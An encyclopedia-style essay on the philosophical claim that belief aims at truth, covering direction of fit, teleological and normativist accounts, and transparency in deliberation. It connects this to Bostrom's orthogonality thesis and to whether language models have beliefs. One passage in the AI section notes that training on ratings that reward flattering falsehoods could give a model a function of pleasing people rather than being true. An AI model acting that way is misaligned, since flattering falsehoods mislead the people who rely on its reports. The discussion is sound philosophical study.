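# Truth as the aim of belief, and whether goals have any comparable aim

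## What it means to say that belief aims at truth

Philosophers of mind often say that belief aims at truth, a phrase that comes from a 1973 essay by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. It marks a way in which believing differs from wishing, supposing and daydreaming. If the last train leaves at eleven, someone who believes it leaves at midnight has made a mistake, but someone who merely wishes it left at midnight has not. Philosophers disagree about what "aim" means here. Some take it literally, as a goal of the believer or a function of her mind, and others take it to be a norm that applies to every belief. They also disagree about whether goals have any comparable aim, which matters for how people expect advanced AI systems to behave.

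An agent that is badly wrong about the world tends to fail at whatever it tries to do. A navigator who is wrong about where the rocks lie is likely to wreck the ship, whether it carries medicine or stolen goods. A strange goal doesn't cause failure in this way. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a machine whose only ultimate goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. That goal would not make the machine bad at planning the count.

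Bostrom generalises the example into the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means, as the sand-counter might pursue a boat. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it cannot be used to predict which goals a given way of building superintelligent systems would produce. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that anyone could easily give such a system a goal of their choosing.

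Arguments about AI risk need a forecast of that kind, and many of them rest on the claim that capability pressure pushes world models towards accuracy but does not push final goals towards any particular content (the asymmetry claim). Capability pressure is any process, such as training or natural selection, that favours systems for performing tasks well. A world model is the part of a system that represents its environment and how that environment responds to actions. The asymmetry claim could be false even if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis were true. If selecting for competence always happened to produce kindly systems, it would push final goals towards particular content, but unkind and competent systems would still be possible. Part of the asymmetry follows from Bostrom's definitions, though. He counts prediction as part of intelligence, so errors that spoil a system's predictions make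 it less intelligent by definition, while an odd final goal does not.

The question of what makes a state a belief, or makes it correct, is separate from the question of what causes a system's beliefs to be accurate. Explaining the asymmetry claim by saying that beliefs aim at truth and goals aim at nothing, so training corrects the beliefs and leaves the goals alone, confuses the two. A man who grew up on propaganda may hold hundreds of false beliefs. They are all beliefs and all incorrect, but neither fact explains how he might come to hold more accurate ones.

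### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

Believing, hoping, fearing and wanting are propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. A person can believe that it will rain, hope that it will, or want it to. Belief also comes in degrees of confidence, called credences, which philosophers usually express as numbers between 0 and 1. The slogan that belief aims at truth fits credences less easily than outright belief, because a credence of 0.7 in rain is not simply false if it stays dry. The essay collection *The Aim of Belief* (2013) lists how such partial beliefs aim at truth among the field's open questions.

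The usual way to contrast belief with desire starts with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), which Sobel and Copp quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective writes down what he buys. If milk is on the list and the man buys cream, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys cream and the detective writes "milk", the mistake is in the detective's record. This difference, which can exist even when the list and the record contain the same words, is now called "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Beliefs are like the detective's record and should change to match the world, whereas desires and goals are like the shopping list, and the world has to change to match them.

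David Hume had drawn a similar distinction in the eighteenth century. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he says that a passion is an "original existence" and copies nothing. Being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or more than five foot high does. Hume later infers that passions, volitions and actions cannot be true or false, since truth consists in agreement with how things are. He allows that we call a passion unreasonable when it comes with a false judgement, either about whether its object exists or about the means to an end. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once he learns better. Even then, Hume says, the fault lies in the judgement. Instrumental goals can therefore be judged against the facts indirectly, through the beliefs that support them, but if Hume is right, final goals cannot be judged against the facts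 at all.

Desires, like beliefs, have content, so a desire for peace is about peace. *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002) warns against reading Hume as saying that passions contain no ideas to give them their objects. The contrast between belief and desire requires only that, when there is no peace, the desire is unsatisfied rather than mistaken.

The contrast has proved hard to turn into a definition. Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief that p tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to last and to dispose the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp reply with counterexamples. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants the 49ers to do well, but loses the desire when they start losing. If the perception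 that not-p is itself a contrary belief, the definition uses the notion that Smith wanted to define. If it is only an appearance, the person may discount it, as the driver does. Sobel and Copp also reject a version in terms of what *ought* to change, because they think it takes for granted the difference between a state that can be true and one that can only be satisfied. Direction of fit remains a fair description of typical beliefs and desires, but it faces serious objections as an analysis of what they are.

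### From Williams's three points to a single feature

Williams introduced the slogan in *Deciding to believe*, and he was casual about it. He offered it as something that could be "roughly summarized" in those words, as *Believing Against the Evidence* records, and it was the first of five features of belief that he went through on the way to another topic, whether one can decide to believe something. He meant three things by it:

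- Truth and falsehood are a dimension along which we assess beliefs, as opposed to many other psychological states.
- To believe that p is to believe that p is true.
- To say "I believe that p" is, in general, to claim that p is true, though in a qualified way.

None of these seems to capture aiming. In *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a course handout on the essay, Selim Berker points out that the first two are equally true of imagining that p and of supposing it for the sake of argument. What one imagines can also be true or false, but nobody thinks that imagining aims at truth. The point about "I believe that p" looks to him like at most a consequence of belief's aim, and it is unclear why it would even follow, since "she believes that p" carries no claim that p is true.

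Later writers kept the phrase but use it differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, they use it to name a single feature that is part of what a belief is and that distinguishes belief from every other attitude. Something is wrong with believing that snow is black, but not with imagining it. Belief is tied to truth more closely than imagining is, but less closely than knowledge is, since nobody can know what is false. The word "aim" suits belief because one can aim at a thing and miss.

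### Assumption and imagination as test cases

Any single feature that explains what it means for belief to aim at truth has to distinguish belief from assuming and imagining. The formula "to believe is to believe true" does not even distinguish it from desire. As Shah and Velleman observe in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), to desire something is to desire it true, and to wish something is to wish it true. They suggest that cognitive attitudes differ from desire because they involve regarding a proposition as true, which they call acceptance, whereas to desire it is to regard it as something to be made true.

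Defining belief as acceptance excludes desire but still includes states that are not beliefs. A mathematician who wants to prove that there is no largest prime begins by assuming that there is one. She reasons as if the assumption were true and doesn't try to make it true, so by the direction-of-fit test it counts as a belief. Yet she thinks it is false and adopted it in order to refute it. Imagination raises the same difficulty. A reader absorbed in a novel represents its events as happening, not as things to be done, but doesn't believe that they are happening.

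David Velleman argued in an earlier paper that belief can't be distinguished by the behavior it causes either, because acceptance in general disposes a person to behave in ways that would satisfy her desires or wishes if p were true. His best-known example is a child who imagines that she is an elephant beside a pail of water and so stretches out her arm, as a trunk, towards a chair. Velleman thinks it is wrong to say that she merely *believes* elephants would do this and wants to act like one, because in that case she would never have entered into the game. Berker goes through the example in a second handout, *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011).

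The argument is open to doubt here. Adults who imagine a bear on the table do not run. Velleman replies that their belief that there is no bear counteracts the imagining, but then the belief overrides the imagining in guiding action, although the two were supposed to motivate alike. O'Brien, in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, objects that the phrase "disposing the subject to behave as if p were true" is too loose to pick out one motivational role. Glüer and Wikforss, in *Aiming at Truth* (2013), raise the possibility of distinguishing belief by both its role in action and how people form it, since assumptions and imaginings are not sensitive to evidence as beliefs are. If some such combination works, one can tell beliefs from other attitudes without giving them a special aim.

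Shah and Velleman distinguish belief from assumption by how people form, revise and give up each. People keep an assumption as long as it serves the inquiry or argument, whether or not it is true, but they form and keep a belief in response to evidence and reasoning. In Shah and Velleman's terms, belief is acceptance regulated for truth. They add that to think of an attitude as a belief is also to apply the standard that it is correct if and only if it is true.

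### What the aim would explain

Philosophers say that belief has an aim mainly because the aim would explain certain features of belief, though their lists of these features vary. Owens, in *Does belief have an aim?* (2003), counts at least three and puts correctness first, and Sullivan-Bissett, in *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function* (2014), also names three. Four features matter most, and few writers expect one account of the aim to explain everything on the longer lists.

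Williams's own concern was the difficulty of believing at will. If you are not in Lisbon, you cannot simply decide to believe that you are, even for a large sum of money. You could bring the belief about through hypnosis or by flying there, but that is like making yourself blush by arranging to be embarrassed. Williams thought that people's inability to believe at will, unlike their inability to blush at will, is not a contingent fact about them. If I could acquire a belief at will, I would know that I could acquire it whether or not it was true. It is then unclear how I could regard the result as a belief, something that purports to represent reality.

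Berker, in reconstructing the argument, finds a possible equivocation. Perhaps nobody can choose to be in the state of believing-p-whatever-the-facts, but it does not follow that nobody can choose, whatever the facts, to be in the state of believing p. Hieronymi argues in *Controlling Attitudes* (2004) that one can no more *intend* at will than believe at will. Intentions are neither true nor false, so if she is right, belief's connection to truth cannot be the whole explanation of the difficulty of believing at will.

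G. E. Moore made famous the puzzle of why it is odd to say "it is raining, but I don't believe it". The sentence contains no contradiction, since it may be raining while I fail to believe it, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The same is true of "I believe that it is raining, but it is not". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this second form with "I assume that p, but p is false", which is acceptable, and "I know that p, but p is false", which is a contradiction. The belief sentence is an intermediate case. According to the explanation that appeals to belief's aim, asserting something commits a speaker to its truth, and believing it involves the same kind of commitment, so the speaker takes on a commitment with one half of the sentence and disowns it with the other.

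When people ask themselves whether to believe something, they respond to evidence that it is true and generally not to the benefits of believing it. An aim at truth would also explain this, but Fileva doubts that the explanation requires one. In *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* (2018), she describes a gravely ill person who comes to believe that she will recover, partly because she thinks that optimism will help. Evidence still limits what this person can rationally believe, since she could not rationally believe that she had *already* recovered. Fileva compares this limit to the law, which constrains someone deciding to take a walk without making legality a second aim of the walk.

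A true belief is correct even if the believer reached it by a bad argument, and a false belief is incorrect even if it benefits her. Berker's second handout explains how Velleman uses this to argue that belief aims at truth rather than at knowledge or practical success. If belief aimed at knowledge, an unjustified true belief would fail to achieve its aim, and we could not explain why it is still correct. If belief aimed at practical success, a useful false belief would achieve its aim, which would leave its incorrectness unexplained. The argument assumes that the aim of belief determines which beliefs are correct, an assumption Velleman later gave up.

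### Constitutive of the concept, or of the nature

A constitutive aim is one that a state or activity must have to be the kind of thing it is. For example, if I put a present in a cupboard without aiming to keep anyone from finding it, I have only stored it, not hidden it. Those who think of belief's aim as a norm prefer to compare it with the rules of chess. Pushing a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only because the rules apply to it and make it legal or illegal. Likewise, on this view, a state is a belief only if someone could assess it as correct if true and incorrect if false.

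This leaves open whether the aim belongs to the concept of belief or to belief itself. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with bachelors and water. Anyone who has the concept of a bachelor thinks of bachelors as unmarried. Water is essentially H2O, but people understood the word "water" for thousands of years before they knew any chemistry. Paul Boghossian and Nishi Shah make the claim about the concept, holding that one has to think of belief as directed at truth to understand what it is. Ralph Wedgwood and Peter Railton make the claim about the nature, holding that a state counts as a belief at least partly because it is directed at truth, whatever anyone's concept includes. Most writers hold that the claim about the nature does not entail the claim about the concept, and several also deny the reverse. A theorist who wants to know whether some unfamiliar creature or machine has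 beliefs needs the claim about the nature, because the claim about the concept would only establish what she commits herself to in calling its states beliefs.

On either reading, the aim differs from the value of having true beliefs. The navigator is better off knowing where the rocks are because she wants to keep the ship afloat, which is a fact about her purposes and the rocks. Guesses and hypotheses are also better when they are true, but they are not beliefs. A constitutive aim also doesn't guarantee much accuracy, just as the rules of chess make some moves illegal without preventing players from making them. Shah and Velleman's version does require some causal connection, since they hold that a state wholly unresponsive to evidence would not be a belief. But they deliberately require only weak responsiveness. People do believe things out of wishful thinking, and a definition strict enough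 to exclude those cases would imply that they are not really beliefs.

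## Truth as a goal or function of belief

The teleological account takes Williams's slogan literally and holds that belief has truth as a goal or a function. Steglich-Petersen (2013), in *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, distinguishes two forms of it. In one, believers intend their beliefs to be true, and in the other, beliefs have the biological function of being regulated for truth. Velleman's account, one of the earliest in the modern debate, combines an intention with a mechanism that serves the same purpose when there is no intention. These versions differ on what has failed when a belief is false and on which creatures can have beliefs.

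Three ordinary beliefs illustrate the differences. A woman looks out of the window and believes it is raining. A father believes his son will pass an exam, largely because he wants it to be true. A dog hears someone open a tin and believes there is food in the kitchen.

### An intention to accept only what is true

On the simplest version, to believe p is to accept p with the intention of accepting it only if it is true. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen defended a view of this kind in 2006. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that believing is accepting a proposition with the purpose of getting its truth value right. A false belief is then a failure in the most familiar sense, because the believer tried to do something and did not succeed. Owens denies that truth is a real goal of this sort, since people weigh their ordinary goals against one another but do not seem to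 weigh truth against other goals when they decide what to believe.

The father's belief fits the account fairly well. If he asks himself whether his son will pass, he thinks he is working out the answer, although his hopes lead him to dwell on the good marks and forget the bad ones. He intends to reach the true answer but carries out that intention badly.

The woman at the window is a harder case. Shah and Velleman object that perception gives people beliefs without any goal or intention on their part, so a definition that required one would exclude most beliefs. The woman may not want to know whether it is raining. People sometimes prefer to have no belief about a matter but cannot help forming one when they encounter the evidence. The dog is harder still, because an intention about one's own beliefs seems to require the concept of belief. *Aiming at Truth* points out that small children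 arguably have beliefs without that concept.

Steglich-Petersen accepts that people form many beliefs without intending anything, but says that such a state can still count as a belief if it is to some degree conducive to the aim someone would have if she set out to form a belief on the matter. Looking out of the window is a good way to find out whether it is raining, so the woman's belief counts even though she was not trying to find out. The dog's belief counts too, since the noise of a tin is a fair sign of food. But these are beliefs only in a secondary sense, and when one of them is false, nobody has failed at anything they were trying to do. The belief has only fallen short of an aim that someone might have had. This seems to get the order wrong for infants, who presumably have beliefs about faces and bottles long before they have intentions about belief.

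Intending to represent only what is true may also not be enough to make something a belief. Berker's handout *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* gives the example of a history teacher who tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil intends to imagine only what is true, and this intention governs what she imagines, but she is still imagining, not believing. The handout suggests replying that she is forming mental pictures rather than accepting propositions. That reply is less convincing if she imagines *that* the Prussians arrived late in the day, which is a proposition.

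### A system that regulates acceptance

In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), Velleman defined believing p as accepting p with the aim of accepting it only if it is true, but he did not require the believer to have that aim in mind. Berker's handout sets out the two ways in which he thought a person could have it:

- The person intends to accept p only if p is true, and this intention regulates whether she accepts p.
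- The person has a cognitive system whose design is to ensure that she accepts p only if p is true, and this system regulates whether she accepts p. Natural selection, education or training, or some combination of these, can supply the design.

Philosophers call the second way "sub-personal" because it works through processes the person need not direct or notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Alexander Bird (2007) among those who locate the aim entirely at this level.

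The word "design" is essential to the definition. If a system only had to revise beliefs in response to evidence, one could define belief by that behaviour without mentioning aims. *Aiming at Truth* therefore reads Velleman as claiming that the mechanism is supposed to do something. A false belief is a failure of the mechanism, much as a flooded cellar is a failure of the pump even if the householder is asleep.

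This version handles the woman and the dog easily, since it doesn't require them to have an intention or a concept of belief. It has some trouble with visual impressions. Two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. Her visual system presumably evolved to show things as they are, yet the impression it gives her is not a belief. Velleman could reply that having the impression is not the same as accepting that the lines are unequal.

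The father's belief raises the question of how strict the regulation has to be. Velleman compares a biased belief with a fantasy. Neither tracks the truth, but the belief has been diverted from tracking it, whereas the fantasy has no tendency to do so. People probably also have mechanisms that push their beliefs away from the truth, such as a tendency to overestimate their own popularity. Velleman therefore requires only that a truth-seeking mechanism plays some part in regulating the belief. The father's belief meets this requirement if he would lose it on learning that his son has failed.

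Some critics think this weak requirement demands too little, while others think it demands too much. Glüer and Wikforss argue in *Aiming at Truth* that appeals to design allow too wide a gap between belief and evidence. A state could ignore the evidence entirely and still be a belief, provided that its mechanism was meant to work differently. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti argue in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief* that some beliefs don't meet even the weak requirement. They draw on experiments in which readers formed beliefs about the real world from stories, even though the experimenters had told them that the stories were fiction and might contain falsehoods. The experiments show that people pick up beliefs carelessly, but they are weaker evidence that no truth-seeking mechanism regulates those beliefs afterwards, since a reader might still drop one on meeting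 contrary evidence.

### Why correctness does not follow from regulation

Velleman originally hoped to explain why false beliefs are incorrect without assuming any norms. He started from the fact that a goal sets a standard of success for whatever someone does in pursuit of it. If an archer is trying to hit a target, a shot that misses is a failure, even without a separate rule about arrows. If believing is accepting something with the goal of accepting only truths, then a false belief is a failure for the same reason. Whether someone has a goal is a matter of fact, so the standard of correctness would follow from a fact about the believer.

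The argument works only for literal goals, and perceptual beliefs do not involve any. When Velleman widened "aim" to include sub-personal mechanisms, he needed the further premise that an attitude regulated by a truth-tracking mechanism is correct if and only if it is true. Shah objected that how a state is regulated does not settle how it ought to turn out. Suppose a press office checks every statement to make sure it will please the minister. If a statement annoys him, the check has failed, but it does not follow that the statement is incorrect.

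Velleman gave up the premise, and in their joint paper Shah and Velleman no longer derive the standard of correctness from regulation for truth. They attribute a literal aim only to judgement, the mental act of affirming a proposition, which must aim to get the proposition's truth value right. According to Steglich-Petersen, Velleman was particularly persuaded by Shah's argument that weak regulation cannot explain why people deciding what to believe attend only to the truth. Steglich-Petersen was not persuaded and still defends the teleological approach.

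A defender of the original argument could say that the press office is the wrong comparison because Velleman spoke of design as well as regulation. A heart that quivers instead of pumping is defective as well as unusual. If biology can supply a standard for hearts, perhaps it can supply one for beliefs.

### The biological function of belief-producing mechanisms

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. The usual explanation is that earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why hearts exist now. Ruth Millikan and others have used this idea of function to explain how a mental state comes to represent one thing rather than another, a project known as teleosemantics. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes it, the mechanism that produces the state must have the right history of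 selection, and the organism must also use the state in the right way. Explaining what a state represents does not explain what makes it a belief, since imaginings represent things too.

Sullivan-Bissett applies the historical idea to belief. She argues that natural selection favoured the mechanisms that produce our beliefs because they produced true ones, and that producing true beliefs is therefore one of their functions. Millikan would call this a "relational" function. A flounder's skin, for example, has the function of matching whatever seabed the fish is lying on, rather than producing any particular pattern. Similarly, the belief-producing mechanisms have the function of producing beliefs that match the facts, whatever those facts are.

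On this version, a false belief is a failure because the mechanism has not done what it was selected for. A mechanism can fail without being broken, as when a decoy duck fools a healthy eye or a sound heart has no blood to pump. Critics of the historical account say it leaves no room for broken mechanisms. If something counts as a heart only because it can do what selection favoured, then something that cannot pump is not a heart, and so not a defective heart. Sullivan-Bissett replies that belonging to the kind also depends on structure, so a heart that cannot pump is still a heart and falls short of the standard for hearts.

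This standard is weak, however. A virus that fails to spread falls short of a similar standard, but nobody thinks that viruses *ought* to spread. Sullivan-Bissett accepts this consequence. She thinks that biology can explain a weak sense in which false beliefs are incorrect, and that the appearance of any stronger norm is an illusion. Biological function therefore does not establish everything that Velleman's argument was meant to establish.

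Creatures with no evolutionary past are another difficulty. In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, a freak accident creates Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that Swampman has no history of selection, so his states have no biological functions and, according to basic teleosemantics, no content. The book calls this arguably a bad result. Velleman's definition has a similar consequence. Nothing designed Swampman's cognitive system, so defenders of the definition would have to deny that he has beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett avoids this because she thinks a state's role in motivating action makes it a belief. In her view, the link to truth holds only for believers with a certain biological history and is not part of what belief is.

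A creature's functions depend on its past, so Swampman, who has no past, has none. He would still walk round the same ditches as the man he duplicates, because how well a creature finds its way depends on its present structure and surroundings. Selection for accurate beliefs can explain both why our belief-forming mechanisms are fairly accurate and why accuracy is their function, but having that function does not make them any more accurate.

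### Whether selection favours truth or usefulness

Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures to reproduce, and a false belief may sometimes do this as well as a true one. The mechanisms that produce beliefs might therefore have the function of producing useful ones, with truth as a side effect. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* cites Stephen Stich (1990) for evolutionary theories on which the aim of belief is survival. Sullivan-Bissett considers two forms of the worry: true beliefs are not always adaptive, and mechanisms that produce true beliefs may not be the best strategy for an organism. Accuracy takes time and energy, and a rabbit that investigates every rustle before it runs may be caught by a predator.

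One reply is that truth explains why beliefs are useful. Pumping is not a side effect of the heart's usefulness, because hearts help animals to reproduce by pumping. True beliefs help in a similarly regular way. When our beliefs are true, "we get what we want by acting on them" (J. T. Whyte, quoted by Sullivan-Bissett). A thirsty animal's belief about where the water is helps it to drink because the water is there, and its belief about where the cliff ends keeps it alive because the cliff does end there. These beliefs have little in common except that they are true, so a mechanism that produces useful beliefs about many different things probably does so by getting most of them right. Truth can be the function even if errors are frequent. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one, and the rabbit's alarm may have the function of detecting foxes even if most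 rustles are only the wind.

The reply does not cover beliefs that help whether or not they are true. A man's high opinion of himself may give him the confidence to make friends, and we can explain that benefit without assuming that the opinion is true. Sullivan-Bissett accepts that our belief-forming mechanisms have a second function, to produce beliefs that help the believer function effectively. The father's belief about his son might then fail by the standard of truth but succeed by this second standard. *Debunking Doxastic Transparency* also denies that belief-forming mechanisms are concerned solely with truth. The reply is good enough to show that truth is a function of these mechanisms, but not that it is their only one.

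### What an artificial system would need

The intention version is the most demanding for an artificial system, which would need something that counts as an intention about what it accepts. Steglich-Petersen's extension requires much less. The system would need to regard propositions as true, and to do so through processes that would serve someone trying to get them right. Large language models might meet this condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the claim that these models track truth as a live hypothesis. Sceptics object that the models' training, which begins with predicting the next word of a text, does not aim at truth. The paper's reply is that a system can track truth as a means to some other goal.

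Velleman's version requires a system designed to keep acceptance in line with truth, and training can supply that design. But it is hard to say what a given course of training designs a system *for*. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model's internal states can be beliefs only if they are supposed to be truthful, and that turning out true in favorable circumstances is not enough. It concludes that models with only the first stage of training do not generally have beliefs. Models might well have them after further training, or if they have a connection to the world such as a camera, or if developers chose the training text for its truthfulness.

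Pumping is the heart's function even though selection favoured hearts only for their effect on reproduction. In the same way, tracking truth could be the function of a model's internal state even though training rewarded only good predictions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly holds that the function of a model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) depends on how they help to reduce its errors in training. But the state has to reduce errors *by* tracking truth, and some text is easier to predict by tracking something else. A model that has to predict an astrology column, for example, will do better by tracking what astrologers say than by tracking whether it is true.

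Training also differs from natural selection. Mutations are random, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes, whereas training changes the weights in the direction of fewer errors. For some theories, the difference matters little. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses Nicholas Shea's list of processes that can give a system's states conditions of success, which includes natural selection, learning from feedback, and whatever helps a single system to persist. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, also notes that learning may be enough without selection on some prominent theories.

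It is less clear whether a model's learning is of the right kind. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) doubts that predicting words could give a model a function that involves the world. It reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that later training on human ratings could do so, because the raters are in effect asking the model to make its outputs match how things are. This depends on what the raters reward. If they approve of a flattering falsehood, the training strengthens whatever produced it, and the model's states may come to have the function of pleasing people rather than of being true.

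## Why deliberation about belief looks only to the truth

The argument that helped change Velleman's mind begins with how people deliberate about what to believe. The blog post *Inquiry and Deliberation* (2005) gives the example of someone offering you a million dollars to believe that the world is flat. You would have an excellent reason to want the belief. But when you consider whether to believe it, you give the money no weight, because it has no bearing on whether the world is flat.

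According to Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, someone who asks herself whether to believe that p must recognise that only the answer to whether p is true settles the matter. Shah and Velleman use the term "transparency" for the way the deliberative question whether to believe that p gives way to the factual question whether p. Supposing and imagining don't work this way. For example, knowing that today is Tuesday doesn't settle whether to imagine that it is Sunday.

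Shah also stresses that we move from asking whether to believe something to asking whether it is true without making any inference. If truth were an optional end, a traveller who discovered that her train had left would need a further premise, such as that it is good to believe truths about trains, to conclude that she should believe it had left, and nobody reasons this way.

Pascal's wager looks like a counterexample because it offers the benefits of believing in God as grounds for believing, but Pascal did not expect it to produce belief directly. As Wald (2015) notes in *Transparency and Reasons for Belief*, Pascal also recommended attending church and taking communion, in the hope that belief would follow. Shah and Velleman say that deliberating whether to believe something means trying to arrive at a belief just by answering a question. Someone who concludes that believing in God would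 benefit her has answered a question, but she still has to do something about her lack of belief.

*Does Truth Govern Belief?* (2005) objects that Shah overlooks the difference between reasons for believing something and reasons for the thing believed. The million dollars is a reason for believing, though it is not evidence about the world's shape. This may be a good objection to the stronger thesis that only evidence can be a reason for belief. It is a weaker objection to transparency, which concerns what can settle the question for someone deliberating, because the money cannot settle it even if it is a reason for believing.

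Richard Moran uses "transparency" slightly differently. His question is whether I *do* believe that p, a question about my own mind, whereas Shah's is whether *to* believe it. Shah and Velleman distinguish two ways of taking Moran's question. If a friend wants to know what I already thought about an election before she asked, I should notice my first answer and avoid reasoning, since reasoning might change the opinion I am trying to report. If she wants to know what I think now, I can reason about it and give her the answer I reach. Neither method is perfectly reliable, because a first answer may be misleading and a reasoned answer may fail to convince the person who reached it.

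Transparency leaves room for bias. A man deliberating about whether his wife is unfaithful may discount good evidence because he wants her to be faithful, but he cannot consciously settle the question on that ground. Wald cites psychological research in which people with an incentive to reach a conclusion were more likely to reach it. They spent longer looking at evidence in its favour and searching their memories for supporting cases. This fits the claim that incentives influence belief only through evidence, but it doesn't show that they can't influence belief directly. For that, Wald relies on Williams's view that nobody could believe at will.

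### Guessing and the exclusivity objection

Owens objects that truth does not work like an ordinary goal of belief, and he compares believing with guessing. A quiz contestant wants her guess to be true, but in deciding whether to guess, she also considers the prize, the penalty for a wrong answer and the time left on the clock. Owens argues that a believer cannot weigh truth against other aims in this way, so belief does not aim at truth the way guessing does. Philosophers call this the exclusivity objection, because considerations about truth seem to exclude all others from deliberation about belief.

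Steglich-Petersen replies to Owens that people do weigh the aim of forming a true belief against other aims, when they decide which questions are worth answering. A detective may want to know who stole a bicycle but give up the question because she has a murder to investigate. While she is trying to find out who stole it, though, a bribe to believe that it was the butler is irrelevant because it doesn't help her find out, just as a bribe to miss the target doesn't help an archer hit it.

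This seems right about the detective, but some of the contrast with guessing remains. A large prize can make a faint hunch good enough for a guess but not for a belief. To explain this difference, a teleologist has to say more about belief than that its goal is truth.

Shah and Velleman themselves give practical considerations a limited role. Suppose you add a long column of figures and get 1,234. You may regard the total as true but treat it as a hypothesis rather than a belief until you have checked the sum. The stakes can reasonably affect this choice. Someone who sees a shape in the shadows has practical reason to *believe* that it is a predator instead of running further tests. A mathematician who seems to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, has reason merely to *suspect* that she has succeeded. In Shah and Velleman's view, these people use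 practical reasons to decide how to classify something they already accept, not whether to accept it.

Conor McHugh goes further and denies exclusivity, holding that considerations other than evidence can carry weight in deliberation about belief. The most persuasive cases concern withholding belief. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms to keep up standards of belief*, take one from Jane Friedman, in which a person feels that it would be morally corrupt to have any beliefs about Middle East politics, and withholds belief for that reason. If this is a real possibility, moral scruples can keep someone from forming a belief that her evidence supports. For the person who wants the million dollars, practical considerations may affect whether she opens an inquiry, when she closes it and perhaps whether she holds back from a conclusion, but they still cannot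 be her grounds for concluding that the world is flat.

### Shah's dilemma for the teleological account

Shah's own objection to the teleological account concerns how strictly belief must be regulated for truth. It can be set out in five steps:

1. When people deliberate about whether to believe something, they treat only considerations about its truth as relevant.
2. Wishful thinking and other influences unrelated to evidence sometimes shape people's beliefs.
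3. If belief requires only weak regulation for truth, with evidence as one influence among several, the requirement doesn't explain why deliberators treat the other influences as irrelevant.
4. If belief requires regulation strong enough to shut out every other influence, a state that wishful thinking has shaped is not a belief, which contradicts premise 2.
5. So regulation for truth cannot explain premise 1 and also leave room for premise 2, and an account of belief must include something more.

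The father who expects his son to pass an exam shows the difficulty. If weak regulation is enough to make his hopeful state a belief, then apparently he could acknowledge his hope as relevant while deliberating and still form a belief. Yet he can't conclude that his son will pass on the grounds that it would be nice.

The teleologist could accept strong regulation but locate it in the design of our belief-forming mechanisms. On this view, the father's hopes influence him only because a mechanism that should respond to evidence alone has malfunctioned. *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), a course handout on the debate, replies that it is not very plausible to treat every such influence as a malfunction. Wishful thinking is common, and some of it may be useful enough for natural selection to have favoured it.

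Steglich-Petersen responds that the strength of regulation can vary. He holds that all beliefs are at least weakly regulated for truth, which Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti identify as central to his response. Someone who deliberates about whether to believe that p also adopts the aim of believing it only if it is true, and this aim makes everything except evidence irrelevant. The father has no such aim while he daydreams about the results, but he acquires it when he seriously asks himself whether his son will pass.

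The handout calls a two-part account of this kind ill-motivated, and adds that hopes can influence people even while they deliberate. The influence of hopes isn't much of an objection, because transparency concerns what deliberators *treat* as relevant. As for the charge of being ill-motivated, Shah and Velleman's own account also combines weak regulation for all beliefs with something extra in deliberation, so they have to show that this addition is better than an aim.

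Viedge, in *Transparency belongs to action, not to belief*, questions whether a theory of belief has to explain transparency. Deliberating is an action. Viedge argues that if transparency appears only when people deliberate, then a theory of action should explain it, and it is no objection to a theory of belief that it doesn't. This blocks the dilemma but leaves open why deliberating about what to believe differs so much from deliberating about what to imagine.

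### The concept of belief as the explanation

Shah and Velleman think that explaining transparency requires a norm. They hold a version of the normativist account, on which belief's aim is a standard that applies to every belief. Roughly, they argue that someone who asks whether to believe that p uses the concept of belief, which includes the standard of truth. They take deliberation to be reasoning aimed at a result that meets the norms for results of that kind. So a person deliberating about whether to believe that p already accepts that her result should meet the standard of truth, and the only way to pursue that is to consider whether p.

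This avoids the dilemma because the concept matters only when someone uses it. Many beliefs come from perception, habit and hope without the person asking whether to believe, and the standard need not control those processes. Even in deliberation, a wish can influence the outcome as long as the person doesn't acknowledge it as relevant.

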